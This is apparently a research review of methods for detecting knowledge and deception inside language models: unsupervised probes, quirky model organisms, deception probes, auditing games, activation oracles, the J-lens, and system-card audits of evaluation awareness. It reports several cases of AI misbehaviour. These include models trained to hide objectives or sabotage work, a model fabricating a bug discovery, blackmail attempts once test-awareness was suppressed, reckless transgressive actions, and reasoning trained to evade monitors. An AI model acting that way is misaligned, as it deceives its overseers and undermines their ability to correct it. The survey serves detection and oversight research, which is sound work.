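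Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

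Even a very good estimator would not protect the diamond by itself, because it would only estimate how often a catastrophe detector flags the model's outputs. A model smarter than the detector could fool the detector, much as a perfect picture over the camera lens would fool a person. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this problem but mostly leaves it aside. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of ARC's plan meant to catch outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.

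## Controlled tests of knowledge and deception detectors

Experiments on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) have to use questions that researchers can already answer. In most experiments, they either hide the answers from the detector or get the model to answer wrongly.

### Finding knowledge without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for knowledge using no labels at all. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No". They subtract from each activation the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the added word doesn't dominate. A linear probe then gives the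 "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
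| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Without the second term, a probe that always output 0.5 would have a perfect score. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models ignored the misleading examples, so the evidence that CCS finds knowledge a model isn't expressing comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

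Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss is not specific to truth. Let h be a yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms of the loss are zero, whichever property h represents. The property that training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

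They then showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, Alice habitually answered wrongly about companies. Almost half the probes gave her wrong answers on that topic, although they did well on other topics.

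Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency conditions would solve the problem. Representing what various people believe can help a model predict human text, and those beliefs are also roughly consistent. This resembles the concern about the human simulator in ELK, except that this probe was not trained on human judgements.

### Models that err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used labels again, but only for questions that people could plausibly label. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt names "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it names "Bob", as in Paulo and colleagues' later test on Mamba. In the addition dataset, for example, the models accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 27 +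 14 = 51, when the prompt names Bob.

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either what is true or what the model will say, because the two agree whenever Alice is named. Bob's prompts separate them. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by:

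gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that has learned Bob's mistakes scores 0.53, which is the floor, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scores 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method, a logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, scored 0.79 and so recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

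CCS recovered 54% when researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they trained it on all the questions, which a method without labels is meant to allow.

Supervised probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore picked the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. The rule applies to any network with layers.

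An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But Johnston et al. later found no such detector that worked on every model and task.

In this experiment, an answer counts as untruthful if it is systematically wrong and the same model gives the right answer under the other name. The definition does not require the model to be trying to mislead anyone.

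### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect strategic deception, which is closer to intent. It means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They trained one probe by having Llama 3.3 70B process factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-playing scenarios.

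*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of their test sets. One consists of role-playing. In two others, the model acts as a trading agent that has traded on inside information and must report on the trade or confirm what it knew. The fourth covers sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. GPT-4o labels each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, so what counts as deception depends partly on another language model's judgement.

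Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. But if only 100 in a million responses were deceptive, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

Later tests suggest that these scores depend heavily on the scenario. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the probe based on contrasting instructions scored from 0.17 to 0.86 across tests, and the one based on role-playing scored from 0.39 to 0.94. Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes that were nearly perfect on familiar data, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, but did far worse when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the score back to about 0.98, even on new styles. Probes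 still failed to transfer from one subject area to another, and no single direction scored above 0.80. These models therefore seem unlikely to have a single deception direction that a probe could use in every setting.

*Rift* (2026) makes a more optimistic claim about transfer between models. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed reference texts. This turns the state of any model into 48 numbers with the same meaning, whatever the length of its vectors, so a probe built on one model can run on another. A probe built on Qwen detected lies in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two other families of transformers. Lying prompts were longer than honest ones (72.9 tokens on average, compared with 42.8), so the study padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the transfer between languages. But the two kinds of prompt presumably also differ in their instructions,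 so the probe may be detecting an instruction to lie. Such a probe could transfer well between models without detecting lies that nobody requested.

### Labelling deception

Scoring a deception detector requires knowing which responses are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence, because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

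One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be misleading its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. An observer could learn more by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. The quirky models, like any model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name, are probably more like the dog that has learned a habit. A detector that works on them might miss planned lies, and vice versa.

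Role-playing also makes the labels uncertain. The insider-trading test gives the model an elaborate trading-bot persona, so the model may treat its task as playing a dishonest character for a user who knows the scene is fictional. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which a secret service agent has to tell the President whether some documents are safe. The model's reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who would likely write prompts like those in MASK, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher or AI engineer.

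A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. With the MASK personas, a single message saying that it could stop role-playing was nearly always enough. If Gemini believes it is Qwen in that conversation, then "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie, and a deception detector is correct not to flag it.

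A knowingly false response may not be an attempt to deceive. In one test, the model is told that a correct answer will help the user build a weapon and is asked to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably caught between refusing and following the format instruction. They add that a weak model might intend to deceive but do it badly.

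These problems are less severe with animals, because we have a good idea of what animals want. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer where it believes the food is from where it looks. We are uncertain about both the beliefs and the goals of a language model, and in a plain conversation the model takes no actions that could contradict its words. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write code or use tools may provide clearer evidence.

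Some developers label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest based on its written reasoning, since a written plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that any deception without such a plan would be labelled honest. A detector could also score well by recognising text about deception.

None of this shows that existing detectors fail on strategic deception. They might generalise well, but nobody can demonstrate that without trustworthy examples. A developer would want such a demonstration before halting a deployment because of a probe.

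### Defining a lie by what the model says elsewhere

The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) drops intent from the definition of a lie and counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Researchers establish the belief by asking the model about the subject several times without pressure to lie. If its answers agree, a later response that contradicts them counts as a lie. Existing detectors did not generalise across the benchmark's different kinds of lie.

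This definition still assumes that a belief stays the same when the context changes, and labelling responses correctly takes work. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 responses in 12 settings. They compared each model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the candidates using everything known about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of these were for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, because some answers that seemed to change under pressure had only varied at random.

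Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that many existing model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait, may never have held the belief they were supposed to be hiding. A detector's failure on such a model would mean little, because there was no lie to find. For their own 13 model organisms, they looked for the hidden belief in the written reasoning and checked whether it carried over to situations unlike those in training. They also tested models that were only prompted to lie. Detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when training had instilled the lie.

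### Hidden secrets and hidden objectives

It can be easier to verify that a model knows a secret than that it is lying, provided the secret affects what the model does. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt or the training data. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations, including with sparse autoencoders.

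Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three families of secret-keeping models. Models in one family deny knowing the user's gender but write replies that suit a female user. Smith and colleagues consider this design promising because the replies are evidence of the knowledge even if the model never admits to it. Each technique is scored by whether another language model, acting as an auditor, can use it to guess the secret. In all three settings, the best technique was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which doesn't use activations.

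Researchers built these secrets themselves, so they may be easier to find than ones that arise in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor some subjects. It first reproduces the Llama 3.3 70B probe to check its code, then trains truthfulness probes on the Chinese models.

Auditing games test a whole investigation. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

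The game was meaningful only if the model had an objective rather than a set of habits. The model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* was first trained on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. Further training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and penalised it for revealing its objective. It then also exploited the other five, as well as new flaws described only in a prompt. This is the kind of evidence Smith and colleagues ask for, because 47 separate habits wouldn't have produced the new behaviour.

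A win doesn't show which method produced it, since each team could combine several. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could compare techniques on it. In a later game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data. Anthropic had not trained these models to hide their sabotage, so the game is an easier test than one with models that conceal it.

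### Reading activations or asking questions

Simply asking a model about lying is a surprisingly strong way to detect it. Hopkins and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked either "Did you lie?" or whether the AI in the conversation had lied. All the models did better with the second wording, perhaps because a model playing a role avoids stepping out of it. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 this way without special training. Some of this success may come from lies that are obvious from the transcript, since some prompts openly told the model to lie.

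Hopkins and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, only slightly better than prompting alone. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with deliberate mistakes in chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-playing. The detectors seem to have learned what each scenario looks like.

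Asking a model can also fail because it has no access to the reason for its answer. In one setting, a star marked an answer as correct. Models that chose a wrong starred answer then gave a plausible reason that never mentioned the star. The part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. In principle, a probe could still find that influence in the activations, but Hopkins and colleagues didn't test this.

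A contest in July 2026 compared the two approaches directly, using models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and the Liars' Bench definition of a lie. Detectors in one track could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a weaker model as a judge. Detectors in the other track could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI, which led both tracks until the last day, published AUROCs for its own entries and the organisers' baselines on two datasets, Iris and Notus. The table shows these AUROCs averaged over the three families.

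| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, no access to internals | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, no access to internals | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with access to internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The winning team, SAIN, scored about 0.95 on the public leaderboard without internals and 0.97 with them. The organisers were to decide the final placings on unreleased data.

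We can learn little about activations from the small advantage of the second track. EleutherAI mainly added a step that shows the model its own conversation and measures whether it leans towards "yes" or "no" when asked if its reply was honest. EleutherAI's probe contributed only when the model had used tools and the judge found no claim to check. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI tested tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones on at least one new dataset.

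Results for one model also didn't reliably predict results for another. On Iris, the best baseline probe scored 0.95 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.48 for Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron combines attention with Mamba layers, which might partly explain the difference, but the model families also differ in training, and the contest didn't separate the effects of architecture and training.

EleutherAI's judge succeeded without using model internals, but it can't check claims about facts that only the suspect knows, which matters for ELK. The judge first answers the user's question itself, before seeing the suspect's reply. It then breaks the reply into separate claims and assesses whether any of them is false or misleading. This finds false statements about checkable facts, which made up most of the lies in the contest. EleutherAI also warns that an agent on a long task can mislead people through omissions or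 a slanted report without making a clearly false claim, and current benchmarks hardly cover this.

Another option is to make the model more honest instead of detecting its lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a range of models that state things they believe to be false. The best techniques it studied were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception.

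### Plain-language questions about activations

An activation oracle combines the two approaches by letting a researcher put a question in ordinary words to a recorded activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to build one:

1. Make a copy of the language model and add a small set of trainable weights.
2. Record activations from the original model while it processes some text.
3. Insert them into the copy at placeholder positions in a prompt that also contains a question.
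4. Train the copy to answer, using conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the text that came before or after the recorded activations.

The last kind of exercise needs no human labels, so researchers can produce it in large quantities. They want the oracle to also answer questions unlike those in its training data. The oracle is a working version of the reporter in ELK and has the same weakness, because people can check its answers only when they already know what the activation contains.

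*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and compare the oracle's scores for the two words. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour the last option.

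A correct answer from an oracle can still be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that. Suppose a user mentions being pregnant and a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is a woman. The oracle could recover the word "pregnant" and say yes, even if the model never drew that conclusion. A fairer test uses a secret that someone trained into the model and that a reader couldn't guess from the text. The same paper proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text the model wrote itself.

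*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines another weakness, blind spots for particular concepts. It trains several oracles identically, except that the activations come either from the original Qwen3-8B or from versions of it that keep a secret word. An oracle with such a blind spot could answer well on other subjects and still fail to report the concept a researcher is looking for.

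*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model itself instead of using a separate copy. This persona can draw on the model's internal states directly, whereas an oracle receives only the activations that a researcher chose to record. Researchers build an oracle from a copy of the model they are studying because the recorded activations must have the same length as the oracle's own. The question about evaluation and deployment would make sense for a model of any design, but researchers would have to train a new oracle before asking it.

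## What developers ask about the internals of deployed models

Developers deciding whether to release a model also want to know whether it believes it is being tested. If it behaves well only because it recognises the test, they can't expect the same behaviour in real use. Developers describe their pre-release tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models include several tests that read or change activations.

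### Would the model behave worse if it didn't suspect a test?

In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its researchers inhibited the internal representations linked to this recognition and looked for changes in behaviour. The blogger thezvi quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In automated audits, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful system prompts and to help with misuse, while other evaluations showed limited effects.

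Anthropic gave two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active when real users make harmful requests.

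The same kind of test gave a more worrying result for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. According to All Things How, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the basic audit mentioned evaluation, but suppressing the representations increased deception more than in earlier models. Anthropic said this needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it. As with the earlier steering result for Claude Sonnet, the suppression may have disturbed something else that affects behaviour.

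### Does the model recognise that it is doing something wrong?

Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview for signs of deception and manipulation that might not appear in the model's output. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. It labelled some of the autoencoder's features "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and checked them for features linked to deception, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The labels are interpretations, and although an active "guilt"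 feature is evidence that the model is representing guilt, it isn't evidence that the model feels guilt.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This matters because clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstands what it is allowed to do, but probably won't help one that knows an action is forbidden and takes it anyway.

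Anthropic's overall verdicts also depend on other evidence. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic rating that model's alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports finding no new concerning alignment properties. It also notes that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Readers can't tell from such summaries how much the evidence from activations affected the decision to release.

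### Representations that a model could put into words

The tests above look for particular concepts. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked a more general question: which of a model's representations can it report and reason with? They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the residual stream h at position t would affect the final state at that position and all later ones (t′), averaged over 1,000 prompts:

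J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

token scores = W × norm(Jh)

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final state into token scores, and norm rescales the vector. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The tuned lens, by contrast, tends to skip intermediate steps and show the model's final prediction.

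Suppose the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers swap the state's coordinates along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". For example, coordinates of 5 and 1 become 1 and 5, while the part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The swap changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

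Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of a state that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and typically about 25 of the vectors are active at once. They claim that it serves the same function in a model as consciously accessible information does in the brain, according to global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. A person can report this information, hold it in mind and use it for many purposes, while other processing continues automatically. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences. The table shows how they tested the claim.

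| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to name an item, such as a sport, and swap its choice for another | With the J-space part of each concept, the new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials; with the rest of the concept, 5% |
| Deliberate control | Ask the model to think of something while it copies an unrelated sentence | The concept often appeared in the lens, but almost never without the instruction |
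| Reasoning | Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases |
| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages and so on | The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | The model named a French author when asked for one in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish |

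The first result follows partly from the lens's definition, which is based on effects on output. The reasoning result is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for the unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each into its J-space component and the rest. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, though it made up only about 10% to 15% of the direction. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. The lens also can't learn a task as a flexible alignment map can, because researchers compute it once from general text before choosing the task.

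The flexible-use result is weaker because the basic swap failed more often than it worked. Most failures involved concepts that were only faintly present in the lens before the swap, such as small numbers. The model may handle these outside the J-space, or its representations of numbers may not match the vectors for single tokens.

To test selectivity more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

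### Using the lens in safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether evaluation awareness was holding back bad behaviour. In their scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the vectors for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13.

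They concluded that recognising the test was only one cause of the good behaviour, because the model usually still refused on ethical grounds. In the main text, they compare the altered model only with the unaltered one. Removing 28 unrelated vectors as a control would help show that the change in behaviour came from removing the recognition.

In another case, from the Opus 4.5 system card, an auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model's reply didn't mention them, which raised the question of whether it had missed them or left them out on purpose. While the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in material that a model reads. The readings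 support the claim that the model took the results for an injection, but showing that this caused the omission requires an intervention, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report one for this case.

They also used the lens in their audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the plan changed and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the questions were unrelated to that objective. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for.

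Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan. If training reinforced a misaligned behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become automatic and bypass the J-space. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-token name, or show them in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection" for prompt injection.

### How far the claim depends on transformers

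None of the five properties refers to layers or attention, and the theory behind them comes from research on brains. In principle, researchers could compute a J-lens for any network that has recordable states, a fixed set of output tokens and a way to calculate how a small change in a state affects the output.

Some of the supporting evidence depends on the architecture, so a recurrent network would need different tests. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly MLPs amplify J-lens vectors to show that many parts of the model can read J-space contents. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified these vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers also identified a small set of attention heads that pass J-space contents between words. When they planted a concept in the model's activations, the model normally reported it in 54% of trials, but in only 9% with these heads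 disabled. Disabling random sets of heads didn't have this effect.

The brain's workspace is thought to rely on recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a transformer's many layers may do a similar job, but they leave the role of architecture as an open question. What a model can produce may matter more than its architecture. A language model acts only by writing tokens, which could explain why its workspace consists of things it could say. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to generate images might also have a visual workspace.

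### Questions about the model's written reasoning

OpenAI's main question about whether GPT-6 Astra recognises a test concerns the model's written reasoning, not its activations. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "verbalized metagaming" means that the model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. A revision six days after publication emphasised that the measure covers only what the model writes. This limit matters because Anthropic's system cards describe evaluation awareness that models did not always put into words.

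Reading a model's chain of thought requires no knowledge of its architecture, but how much the text reveals depends on training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write long chains of thought. If training also penalised suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to leave it out of the text without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card refers to a practice of not training on the chain of thought.

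In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile".

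Architecture may have contributed too. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* says OpenAI attributes little or none of the change to a new technique, recurrent depth, but the post's author has doubts. If the technique runs the same layers several times, as its name suggests, it would allow the latent reasoning described earlier. Written and internal reasoning steps can partly replace each other. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its ability to solve maths problems if it could write out its working.

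Training can also change what the J-lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. Removing the vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22. This supports the claim that the model reasons with things it could say. But it shows that a developer can put reassuring words into the J-space through training, so auditors should check that these words still affect behaviour.

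### Which results outsiders have checked

Developers reported most of these findings about their own models. Outsiders have reviewed the system cards, mainly by reading them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, for example, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that many of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same concern limits an unusual check on Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment section. Mythos Preview did raise problems, including open questions about the evaluation-awareness results.

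The J-lens has had more outside scrutiny. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, along with a version of the lens for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on one of those models. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, 2026), who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the study. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the study's authors, and the paper changed partly in response. This exchange tested the reasoning and the comparison with the brain, but it did not independently replicate the results. Outside researchers would need access to Sonnet 4.5's activations to repeat the blackmail experiment on it, and Anthropic does not offer that access to the public.
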